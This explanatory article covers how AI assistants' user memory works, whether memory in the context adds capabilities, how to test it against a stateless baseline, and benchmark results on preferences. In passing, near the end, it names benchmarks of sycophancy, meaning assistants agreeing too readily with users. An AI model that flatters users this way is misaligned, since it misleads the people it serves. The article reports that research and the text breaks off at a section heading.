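# Does an AI assistant's memory of its user change what the model can do?

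## How an assistant remembers its user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Since 2024, their makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have added features that save information about a user and bring it into later conversations. For example, someone who mentions in March that she is vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes in June without having to ask for them. Most people call this memory. The fuller name, user memory, distinguishes it from a computer's memory chips and from what a model learned in training.

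### Weights and context

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, software runs the model over a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. Further training on example answers and human ratings makes the model able to hold a conversation. After training, the weights stay the same in ordinary use. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, quotes an Anthropic engineer as saying that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes.

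The other ingredient is the context, all the text the model reads before it writes its next word. In a chat, the context includes the company's instructions, everything said so far and the newest message. Willison, a programmer, compares the model to a stateless function, a procedure that keeps nothing between calls. Even within a single conversation, the model keeps no record of the previous message, so the software sends it the conversation again each time. The context has a maximum length, measured in tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and a conversation that exceeds the limit loses its earliest parts.

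With W for the weights and C for the context, the whole arrangement fits on one line:

next word = f(W, C)

The model's output depends only on C, W and some deliberate randomness in choosing among likely words. Web pages and the output of tools are also part of C. So anything an assistant carries from one chat to the next must be in C or W, and the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini put it in C.

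Willison warned in 2024 that people who had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot were wasting their time. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) conceded that this was no longer true for paying users, because ChatGPT had begun to draw on all their past chats. Both statements hold if we distinguish the model from the system. The model is only the weights, which the pasting had not changed. OpenAI had changed the system, which also includes the model's memory, tools and instructions.

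### One remark, followed through ChatGPT

Suppose a user mentions in March, while asking ChatGPT about something else, that her oven thermometer reads 250 °C when the dial says 230.

1. Some time after the chat, a background process goes through her conversations and selects what looks useful for later. OpenAI calls this "dreaming". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current version, contrasts it with the original feature, which wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember".
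2. The process works the remark into a running summary of the user. It also revises the summary as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July.
3. In June she opens a new chat and asks about a loaf of bread, and ChatGPT's software adds text from her memory to the context. How much text is less clear. The help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a search for relevant context when this is likely to improve the response. Khemani (2026), in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk that draws on a year of reverse engineering these products, reports that an entire profile of the user enters every new conversation.
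4. The model reads the company's instructions, the memory text and the question as one stretch of text and writes its answer. A "Sources" label underneath may point to the old chat that contributed, though OpenAI warns that the label can leave things out.

None of the four steps touches the weights. The part of her context that comes from memory might look like this (the block is invented):

```
Answer style: short, metric units, no preamble.
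Vegetarian.
Teaches chemistry at a secondary school in Leeds.
Home oven runs about 20 °C hotter than the dial (checked March 2026).
Bakes most weekends, currently rye.
Rye loaves: sliced same day, gummy twice; left overnight, fine.
```

Her question is whether to change anything in a rye recipe that calls for 45 minutes at 230 °C. Without the block, a sensible model might answer:

> That's a reasonable setting for a rye loaf. Ovens vary, so it's worth checking that the centre has reached about 97 °C before you take it out. The bread is ready to slice once it has cooled completely on a rack.

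With the block:

> Set the dial to 210 °C and keep the 45 minutes. Slice it tomorrow.

The line on answer style did little except shorten the reply. The line about the oven corrected a setting that would have overbaked the loaf. But the model could already subtract 20 from 230, and would have done so if she had typed the fact about her oven into her question. The last line carried over a lesson from two failed loaves. The other half of the block took up room without affecting the answer. If she deletes the line about the oven, and no older chat supplies the same fact, the next answer goes back to 230.

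In one such pair from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks what to buy so that automatic flash exposure works with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general shopping list and leaves the compatibility checks to the user. With the camera, housing and both flash units stored in memory, it names a specific trigger for one flash and a different converter for the other. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, so it is a best case, but it shows how much more useful a few stored facts can make an answer.

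Real profiles are longer and messier than the invented block. Willison got ChatGPT to print his in 2025. It recorded that he lives in Half Moon Bay, California, likes pelicans, and tends to ask for recalculations and alternative sources. It also included his average message length and a count of his messages with "good interaction quality". Khemani's profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.

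### The main designs in late 2026

The simplest design is a list of saved facts. Willison documented the first version of ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 (*9 posts tagged "llm-memory"*). The model had a tool named "bio", and any text it sent there would appear in the context of future conversations. Users could read the list and delete entries. ChatGPT still offers this as "legacy saved memories" where the option is available. Gemini has a similar list, which users can add to in the settings or by asking in a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Saved facts go stale because a plain list doesn't remove entries that stop being true. Khemani's list still had him on his way to Bengaluru while he was giving his talk in San Francisco.

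Running summaries are meant to fix that by rewriting the record in the background, but they introduce new errors. Khemani's ChatGPT profile listed trips to both Thailand and Turkey over the same dates in 2025. He had used ChatGPT to compare the two countries, then went to Thailand, and has never been to Turkey. Compressing the chats had removed the distinction between considering a trip and taking one. A user may not easily catch such a mistake, because the summary page in ChatGPT's settings gives only a high-level view, which Khemani describes as a model's summary of a profile that was already a model's summary.

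Claude has moved in the other direction, from a summary to separate saved topics. Until 2026 it condensed a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, which Khemani measured at about 1,000 tokens of full sentences. His account of Claude now applies only to the legacy version, which some Enterprise customers still have. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, says that Claude saves topics during a chat. Each topic is a short file that the user can open, correct or delete, and a correction applies to every later conversation. This looks more like the old list of saved facts than like ChatGPT's summary, except that the user doesn't have to ask for an entry.

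Google publishes less about how Gemini remembers its users. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini determines whether a user's instructions, past chats or data from connected Google apps, such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube, could help with an answer. Khemani adds, in a single remark, that Gemini keeps a running profile and logs when it created and last updated each entry.

Search of past chats works by retrieval, in which the system finds the best matches in a store of text and places them in the context. Claude offers this on paid plans, and each search appears in the conversation as a visible step. When Claude first got memory, in August 2025, it had only search. Every chat began blank, and the model had one tool for finding old conversations by topic and another for finding them by date. According to Khemani, ChatGPT has since gained a comparable tool. A search can bring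 back the original wording, including the part where the user was still undecided about Turkey. But it helps only if the model runs it, and the model may never do so without a hint that an old chat matters. That is presumably one reason both products now combine search with a standing record.

Users can also write the text themselves. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compares what the main products allow as of September. In ChatGPT, a standing instruction that applies to every conversation can have up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on a paid one. A project, which is a folder with its own instructions and documents, can hold five files in free ChatGPT and 25 or 40 in the paid versions. Claude gives each project a separate memory, and ChatGPT can be set to do the same, which keeps details from one client's work out of another's.

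The notes that coding agents keep for themselves differ from other assistants' memory. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer with little supervision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context. *How Claude remembers your project*, published by Anthropic, describes two kinds of file that carry information between sessions. The programmer writes one kind, named CLAUDE.md, which contains rules and conventions for the project. The agent writes the other kind as it works, recording details such as the command that builds the software or what it learned from tracking down a bug. At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index file, whichever comes first. The agent opens its more detailed files only when a task calls for them. Anthropic warns that the model is not guaranteed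 to follow either kind of file, and that it may follow instructions less well when a file is longer than 200 lines.

These memories are plain text, so users can move them from one assistant to another. Anthropic and Google both offer import tools that work by copy and paste: the user gives the old assistant a prompt asking for everything it has stored, then pastes the reply into the new one. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration, in which the transferred memory is a block of text titled "User Onboarding Memory Log". Copying and pasting text this way could not transfer a change in ChatGPT's weights to Gemini.

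### Preferences, facts and procedures

The designs work differently, but what they store matters more for judging their effects. The table sorts the companies' own examples by content. The entries for chat search and project files show what a user could put there.

| Where the text sits | Preferences | Facts | Procedures and lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | vegetarian; a person not to bring up | camera equipment; home area | none among OpenAI's examples |
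| Claude's topics | how the user likes to communicate; coding style | colleagues, deadlines, how a team defines its metrics | none listed as such |
| Gemini's saved info | always give vegetarian recipes | owns no car; teaches English | none among Google's examples |
| Search of past chats | anything the user once typed | anything the user once typed | a worked solution, if the search finds it |
| Project files and instructions | rules on tone and format | briefs, case files | whatever the user writes down |
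| Claude Code's notes | code style; which package manager to use | what the tests need in order to run | build commands, debugging lessons |

Preference memory stores statements of how a user wants to be answered or what they like. Experience memory stores notes, records and procedures from earlier tasks so that later tasks go better. Consumer assistants mostly store preferences, along with many facts. The export prompt that Anthropic gives to people switching to Claude, which Willison reproduces, is a fair guide to what the company expects to find in a rival's memory. It asks for instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects and goals, tools and programming languages, and preferences and corrections. It ends with a catch-all but has no category for methods that worked or failed.

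To know what kind of memory a system has, one has to read its contents, because the product's name doesn't settle the matter. A user can ask Claude to remember a ten-step method, and much of what a coding agent writes down consists of preferences. Facts are also hard to classify. "Owns no car" mostly affects recommendations, while a team's definition of its metrics determines whether the figures in a report are correct. Anthropic also advises programmers to move multi-step procedures out of CLAUDE.md and into "skills", text files that Claude Code loads when they seem relevant, so the most procedural material may be stored outside anything with "memory" in its name.

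### The alternative: changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new material. It changes W, whereas memory changes C. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so a personal version for each user would require a separate copy of the whole model. Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts only a small add-on, which modifies the weights' effect while the model runs. Because the add-on is small, many users or tasks can share one copy of a large model, each with its own adapter.

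The big consumer assistants don't describe their memory as working this way. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches that off, but this trains models that everyone shares, not a private set of weights for each user. Khemani describes a cycle in which a profile shapes chats and the chats then update the profile. He calls this a form of continual learning that happens outside the weights. He leaves open whether it will ever move into the weights for individual consumers, mainly because of cost. An individual can't spread the expense of training over many employees or customers, as a business can.

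OpenAI's published measurements can't settle whether memory in the context is only a convenience. One argument for calling it a convenience is that it tells the model what a user prefers, whereas a new skill needs new weights. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that from 2025 to 2026 the company's score for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and its score for adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The recall test uses prompts that call for facts about the user, so an assistant without memory would mostly fail it, however capable its model was.

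Willison came across a harder case by accident. He was testing whether an OpenAI model could work out where he had taken an ambiguous photograph of his own neighbourhood, then realised that ChatGPT could tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, so he had to start the experiment again. Memory gave the system an advantage at a task that seems to require skill, although its weights had not changed. The baker's oven is a smaller example of the same problem, because one stored line turned a wrong answer into a right one. Both cases raise the question of whether memory changes what the model can do or only how it answers.

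## Deciding what counts as a new capability and how to test for it

Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a book on building a language model from scratch, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026* that memory adds no new abilities. When Fridman asked how these systems remember people, Raschka said they mostly do it by "stuffing things into the context". He considered this expensive, because the extra tokens cost money, and limited in what it can do: "I think it's more like a preference or style." He said people who use a model for maths can add earlier knowledge this way, or tell it to do what they preferred last time, but "it doesn't unlock new capabilities." For that, he said, people still use LoRA adapters.

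### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Memory reaches the model as text in its context.
2. Text in the context steers the model but leaves its weights unchanged.
3. What memory systems store is mostly preference and style.
4. Therefore memory adds no skill, and a new skill needs new weights.

The statements about text and weights describe how memory works in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026, and they hold whatever a user stores. The statement about preferences describes what these products' memories currently contain. It could become false without any change to the models if users began saving methods instead of preferences. It is only roughly true now, because the same products also store many facts and Claude Code keeps debugging lessons.

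It is also unclear whether Raschka's conclusion rests on the mechanism of memory or on its contents. If the mechanism alone rules out new capabilities, the contents are irrelevant, and a perfect manual would help no more than a note about tone. If the contents matter, better contents might add capabilities even though the mechanism stays the same. Raschka was answering a question aloud, so it would be unfair to expect him to have specified which. But unchanged weights don't imply that the system can complete no new tasks. A function that never changes can give different results for different inputs, as when the baker's assistant gave the wrong oven setting for one input and the right one for another.

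"Can do" can refer to the model or to the whole system, which makes the gap easy to miss. Earlier in the same conversation, Raschka called tool use a "huge unlock", since a model with a calculator no longer has to memorise sums. He said such techniques improve how people use the model but don't necessarily improve the model itself. He seems to have counted only the model when he judged memory, although he had counted what the whole system could newly do when he judged tools. A stored note that let the system succeed at tasks it had previously failed would also be an unlock by the standard he applied to calculators.

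A model's weights produce nothing without input, so "what the model can do" has to mean what it can do when given certain text, and someone has to decide which text is allowed. The model can do almost anything if any text is allowed, because the text might include the answer. But if it gets only the bare question, it can't solve the baker's oven problem, even though it can subtract 20 from 230. The solution is to define a capability as the tasks a model or system completes correctly under stated conditions: what is in the context, which tools are available, how much time or money the system may spend, and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails once may succeed on one try in a hundred, which is why researchers use repeated sampling to look for latent ability.

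Some of the disagreement is only about what "learning" means. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview of the debate from early 2026, defines learning as a model updating its weights. On that definition, storing memory as text isn't learning, however well it works. Fridman took the broader view that a model can learn either by loading information into its context or by changing its weights. We can't predict from either definition how many tasks an assistant with memory will get right.

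### The dispute over learning on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which he thought impressive, but they did not improve. With a model, he wrote, "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box." His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing many small things about the audience and about him.

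His illustration was a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave immediately. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Yet the same essay contains evidence that text can improve a model's work. When Patel co-writes an essay with a model, its first four paragraphs or so are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it the result. It then starts to make good suggestions, although only its context has changed. He objects that the improvement disappears when the session ends, and that a summary saves too little of it. He describes Claude Code undoing an optimisation that had taken work to find, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. A better summary would have included that reason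 and prevented the mistake.

In August 2026, Patel made a stronger claim in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. This time he imagines an endless queue of students, each leaving notes for the next, and argues that no text would let the Nth student play well on the first try. He says the experience has to go "into the brain" at some point. If the same is true of language models, the problem is text itself, and better summaries won't fix it.

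The saxophone analogy works for tasks whose basic steps the model can't perform, but it gives no way to tell which tasks those are. A beginner on the saxophone lacks control of lips and fingers, which written instructions can't provide. A model that edits transcripts already writes fluent English but doesn't know what a particular host wants, so it is more like a professional saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band, who could make good use of a page of notes.

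Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, commented on Patel's essay that models do lag behind people in judging their own work and in how much they learn from each example, but that these are differences of degree. For the podcasting jobs, he thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, though nobody had yet packaged that as an easy feature. He also pointed out that on many tasks, something other than a limited ability to learn on the job holds the models back. If a system fails a task because it reasons badly, a memory test on that task may show no benefit even when the memory works well.

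Patel (2025) makes a less direct argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for custom practice environments to train models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He found it hard to see why they would bother if models were close to learning such things on the job. But this spending is weak evidence about what memory can do, because a company with many users might prefer to teach Excel once, in the weights everyone shares, even if each assistant could learn it separately.

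Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to the first essay in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He expects that "language model systems" will continually learn, though not in the way humans do, and compares the industry to aircraft makers who long ago stopped trying to build a bird. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he accepted that a human editor corrects a mistake after being told once and that a model can't modify itself like this. He suggested giving the model more context, such as every blog post someone has written and a description of the style they like. Few people supply this much. He said a capable model that had this context would have the "appearance of learning fast".

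A client who sees the editor stop making the mistake may not care whether the learning is real or apparent. The difference appears only when someone removes the documents. Lambert gives little evidence that the approach works. In the reply he mentions that ChatGPT's memory has "gotten far better for me", which is one user's impression.

The most developed version of this position is called "prosaic continual learning". Claude Code already keeps short notes and detailed files, and this approach would extend them to other jobs. The notes would hold knowledge about a workplace, while greater intelligence would come from the next model release, which would inherit the notes. Supporters think this could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Space is limited, but if each job adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the system does ten jobs a day, half a million tokens of reserved context last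 50 days, and a newer model might then compress the notes. Writing good notes is harder, because the model has to predict what a fresh copy of itself will need. One proposal is to train models to write better notes by scoring the later runs that depend on them. This would change the weights, but the change would be shared across users and contain nothing about any particular user.

In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin argue for putting the knowledge itself into the model's weights. They founded Engram, a company that trains adapters for individual teams. Biderman compares present memory systems to sticky notes, which are useful but don't replace the intuition a person brings back to work the next day. Lin describes an employee who hears about a colleague's research and recalls a related project that nobody had asked about. A search finds only what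 someone thought to search for, and she says associations like this one "can only happen in weights".

"Only" is too strong, because the model could connect both projects without any search if a summary in the context mentioned them. But no summary can hold everything a company has written over several years, so the claim becomes more plausible as the material grows. Biderman also says that a model trained on a team's material can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would need 100,000. Engram sells this service, and the founders gave no test results in the interview. They expect retrieval and tools to remain useful, and Biderman calls the choice of what to put in the weights an unsolved problem.

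Not everyone agrees that adapters provide what memory lacks. Transformer compares a LoRA adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but hopeless for turning it into a motorcycle repair manual. Sticky notes have also been used as a metaphor for the limits of text. A test needs a more exact account of what a memory might change than these metaphors provide.

### Four effects that look alike

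An assistant that gives better answers after a month of use may have changed in any of the ways below.

| Effect | Example | What happens if someone deletes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Changed manner | Replies are short and use metric units | The old manner returns, and about as many answers are correct |
| Supplied fact | The oven runs 20 °C hotter than its dial | The wrong setting returns |
| Supplied procedure | Convert electronics prices from cents to dollars, then add up the sales | The wrong totals return |
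| Lasting skill | A model trained on worked examples can read a rare notation unaided | Nothing, because the skill is in the weights |

The manner of a reply can affect whether it is marked correct. If a task requires a particular format, a stored preference for that format will raise the score, and a stored preference for very short replies might lower it by cutting out intermediate steps the model needed.

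Facts and procedures overlap. "Electronics prices are in cents" is a fact, and any competent model can derive the procedure from it. Lin sees no real distinction between facts and skills, since the same training methods handle both. The difference still matters in practice for someone judging a memory system, because a fact helps with the questions that depend on it, while a good procedure can help with a task its writer never saw.

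While a model's weights stay fixed, text in its context can't give it a lasting skill, because the effect ends when the text is removed. If "new capability" means only a lasting skill, then memory never adds one, and no experiment could show otherwise. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out memory increasing the number of tasks an assistant gets right.

Changing a model's weights does not necessarily add a skill. An adapter trained on someone's emails, for example, may reproduce only her greetings and sentence length, which is a change in style.

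### Gain over a stateless baseline

The basic test is to run the same system on the same tasks twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before each task. The second run is the stateless baseline. Both runs need the same model version, instructions, tools and spending limits. Otherwise, testers could mistake the effect of a model upgrade for an effect of memory.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turned this comparison into a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring. They test the system as a whole and allow any combination of model and learning mechanism. For each task t, they define the gain as

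g = r(stateful) − r(stateless)

where r is the reward, or score, on that task. The stateful run can use everything the system has kept from earlier tasks, and the stateless run can't. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for the system affects both scores, so subtraction removes it.

A rising score would be poor evidence by itself, because the later tasks might be easier. A high score is also poor evidence, since a strong model may get it without using its memory. In the benchmark's terms, a weak system can have a low reward and a large gain.

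To compare gains across tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (average r(stateful) − average r(stateless)) / (r(max) − average r(stateless))

Here r(max) is the highest average reward obtainable. The measure comes from education research, where Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of test results from introductory physics courses. A system that goes from 50% to 70% gains 20 points and has a normalised gain of 0.4. One that goes from 90% to 95% gains only 5 points but has a normalised gain of 0.5, because it closed half of the remaining distance to 100%.

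Normalised gain can mislead when the baseline is already high. A fall from 90% to 80% gives a normalised gain of −1, which looks severe but may reflect only a few tasks. Reporting the plain gain as well is safer.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula. Asawa and colleagues require tasks on which a system starts well below the maximum score. The tasks must also share some hidden structure that a model couldn't know from its training, and earlier tasks must give feedback that helps with later ones. In one of their tests, a system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose labels are deliberately obscure. A column called "vrf" records whether a review is verified, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system that works out these details early can reuse them on later questions, but a migration halfway through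 renames tables and makes some of its notes wrong.

A collection of unrelated exam questions has no such structure, so an experience memory would probably produce no gain on it, and the result would provide very little information about the memory. The opposite error is to let the memory contain answers to the test questions, because the score then measures copying.

Testers also need to check what the reward measures. In the database test, the system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. A system that already answered every question correctly could therefore earn a higher reward by using fewer queries, without answering anything new. Using fewer queries can add a capability when the limit is tight, since a question that takes 16 queries can't be answered with 15. But a tester who wants to measure capability should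 count correct answers separately from the queries used to get them.

### Two controls

The wiped baseline shows whether the score changed. Two more runs help to explain why.

One control gives the system irrelevant memory of the same length and format, such as notes on a different subject. Any stored text makes the context longer and may distract the model, or conceivably help it, for instance by prompting it to work more carefully. If irrelevant notes leave the score at the baseline and relevant notes raise it, the content of the relevant notes is responsible for the improvement.

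The other control is to wipe the memory and type the same information into the question. The wording should be identical, because a difference in wording could also change the score. This separates the effect of the information from the effect of the system that stores and delivers it. A lower score with stored notes than with typed ones suggests that the system failed to find a note or cut part of it. If the score is higher with stored notes, the explanation is probably an ordinary one, such as the memory containing something extra or the notes working better where the software puts them.

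### An invented test with 200 tasks

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant's memory helps with questions about a sales database. It gives the assistant 200 new questions and marks each answer right or wrong. The preference memory contains lines about tone and layout. The task notes come from 50 earlier questions and record how the tables fit together and which queries failed. The memory doesn't change during the test, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. All the figures are invented.

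| Run | Solved | Newly solved | Newly failed | Gain | Normalised gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped | 100 | | | | | |
| Preferences | 104 | 24 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Irrelevant notes | 98 | 9 | 11 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.82 |
| Task notes | 140 | 46 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00000001 |
| Same notes, typed by hand | 140 | 45 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | under 0.00000001 |

"Newly solved" and "newly failed" are relative to the wiped run. With preferences, the reward rises from 100/200 to 104/200, so the gain is 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. The largest possible gain was 0.50, so the normalised gain is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. With task notes, the gain is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and the normalised gain is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

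The p-values come from an exact McNemar test, which suits two runs on the same tasks. It ignores every task that both runs solved or both runs failed, since those show no difference between them. If memory had no effect, each remaining task would be as likely to switch from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. With preferences, 44 tasks switched and 24 of them switched to right. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

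p = 2 × P(24 or more heads in 44 tosses) ≈ 0.65

Fair coin flips would produce this result about two times in three. With task notes, 52 tasks switched, 46 of them from wrong to right. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in a hundred million.

So the company has no good evidence that preferences affect the number of correct answers, but it also hasn't shown that they make no difference. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −4.5 to +8.5 percentage points, which includes improvements large enough to matter. If preferences actually add two points, and tasks switch between right and wrong as often as they did here, the company would need about 4,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

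The 24 newly solved questions may not show a new capability. A language model's answers involve some randomness, so a second wiped run would also solve a few questions that the first one failed. Someone selling the preference memory could make it look like a new capability by showing only those 24. Running the baseline twice shows how many tasks switch by chance. Asawa and colleagues average five runs per task, and vary the order in some cases, partly to reduce this noise.

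The task notes, by contrast, did improve results, with an interval of about 13.5 to 26.5 points. Irrelevant notes of the same length had no detectable effect, so the improvement comes from what the task notes contain. Six answers went from right to wrong. Some of those changes may be chance, but the company should review them in case a note is out of date.

The assistant gets the same total when someone types the notes in by hand. Suppose the typed and stored runs disagree on ten questions, five in each direction. Then any real difference between them is probably smaller than about three points, and the memory software is delivering the notes without much loss. The memory still adds more than convenience here, because the assistant worked out the notes during its earlier tasks, and an employee who had never seen them could not have typed them in. For the baker, memory adds only convenience,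 because she already knew about her oven.

If the company deletes the notes, the assistant should go back to about 100 correct answers. The model itself can do no more than before, but with these notes the system solves 70% of questions of this kind instead of 50%.

The company still wouldn't know whether the notes supplied facts or a procedure. To find out, it could test the assistant with the same notes on a second database that has different tables and labels. Notes about where the prices are would be useless or misleading there, while a habit such as checking the units before adding anything up might still help. Any gain that remained on the second database would be a better guide to how the assistant will do on unfamiliar work than the gain on the first.

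To test a trained adapter, the company has to compare the adapted model with the original model on the same questions, both with an empty context. If it leaves its notes in the adapted model's context, it can't tell how much of the score comes from the weights. A further run that gives the original model the notes would test Engram's claim directly, especially on questions that depend on a connection nobody would think to search for.

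## What stored preferences change in the answers, and what they cost in accuracy

The invented company's 200-question test was too small to show whether its preference memory helped, hurt or did nothing. Researchers have run much larger tests on real models. Some measure whether stored preferences change the answers in the way the user wanted, which the invented company assumed. Others compare accuracy with and without the preferences.

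### Remembering a preference without acting on it

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) opens with the example of a user who asks an assistant to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. The assistant may have lost the information about the allergy, or kept it and failed to use it, but the bad suggestion looks the same either way.

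To separate these causes, the study tests every preference twice. The Know test is a direct question about the preference ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The Act test is a task where the preference ought to matter but isn't mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic. The tests run in separate sessions so that neither can serve as a reminder for the other. In the Act test, GPT-5 compares the answer with a stateless baseline, which is the same model's answer without memory. The answer passes only if it takes better account of the preference than the baseline does. Models with no history pass fewer than 3% of the Know questions, so guessing barely helps on that test.

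The study covers 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users and 16 systems. Its main measure is the share of remembered preferences that a system also acts on:

utilisation rate = passed both tests / passed the Know test

The best systems reach only about two thirds on average. When users had stated their preferences outright, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reading the whole chat history, recalled 99.5% of them and acted on 71.9%. GPT-4o recalled 99.0% and acted on 37.7%. Recall was much worse for details that came up in passing, like the allergy in the email. Gemini recalled 56.1% of those.

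Feng and colleagues looked at 722 cases in which Mem0, a memory system that extracts separate facts from chats, had recorded the user's preference but the answer didn't follow it. Adding the original stretch of conversation to the context fixed 31% of these failures, and stating the preference in plain words fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the answer still didn't follow the preference even when the context included a sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy". So about five in six failures came from how the information reached the model. Typing a stored note into the question by hand is meant to reveal this kind of failure. The model behind Mem0 was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably be better at picking an allergy out of a conversation. The test may also be too strict, because memory can't improve an answer that would have suited the user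 anyway.

Systems acted least often on health preferences, which include allergies. An allergy is a fact about the user rather than a preference, so recommending pad thai with peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy is a wrong answer.

### Preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can also follow a preference too faithfully. Someone who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat doesn't want them in a letter to a court clerk. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the stored profiles of ten invented users and had them write 39 kinds of formal message, for instance to a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Each profile had about 152 entries, five of which were preferences about matters such as tone, formatting and nickname. Human annotators decided which preferences suited which message. For example, bold type is fine in a letter to the tax office, but a humorous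 tone isn't.

One of the resulting messages explains a user's rental history to a tenant screening company from the perspective of a comedian, and another greets a property insurance agent with "It's Rambo here!" The table gives the results for four of the models, before and after the researchers added an instruction to apply only the preferences that suit the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
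|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these results. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere, and that prompting doesn't fully solve the problem. That seems right for DeepSeek. But a single instruction removed most of Gemini's misuse and lowered its appropriate use by only four points, so Gemini must already have been able to distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, even though it didn't do so by default. Switching on step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse in the two model families where the researchers tried it, because the models applied more of the unsuitable preferences as well as more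 of the suitable ones.

Stored preferences can also mislead an assistant on everyday requests. If a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, a search of the memory will find that preference because it is on the same topic, and the assistant may recommend fast tracks. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark built around such cases. For each stored preference, the model must decide whether to ignore it, mention it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer.

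The paper reports that models scored 40% to 90% lower than people, relative to the human score. With several preferences in the context, people classified 93% of them correctly and the best model 56%. When every preference attached to a request had to be classified correctly, people managed 73% and the best models 6%. The models did worst when they should have ignored a preference. When the context held a single irrelevant preference, people ignored it 86% of the time and the models between 6% and 38%, although the prompt included an instruction to judge whether it applied.

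The paper also says that stronger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. This is true among the three larger models, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 38%, GPT-4.1 28% and GPT-5 12%. But Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four, scored 6%, so the four results together don't show much of a trend.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had users judge answers themselves, whereas the tests above all rely on someone else's idea of what the user would want. 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with their personal memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the prompt encouraged the model to work in personal details wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Preferences differed more between models than between instructions.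 People preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (59.5% to 30.7%).

The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so ordinary use would presumably produce many more ties. Their result still counts against the assumption that more personal detail means a better answer. They also cite two earlier benchmarks of memory overuse. OP-Bench covers irrelevant personalisation, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user). PersistBench covers sycophancy and the use of memories from one area of a person's life in answers about another.

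### Preferences that have changed

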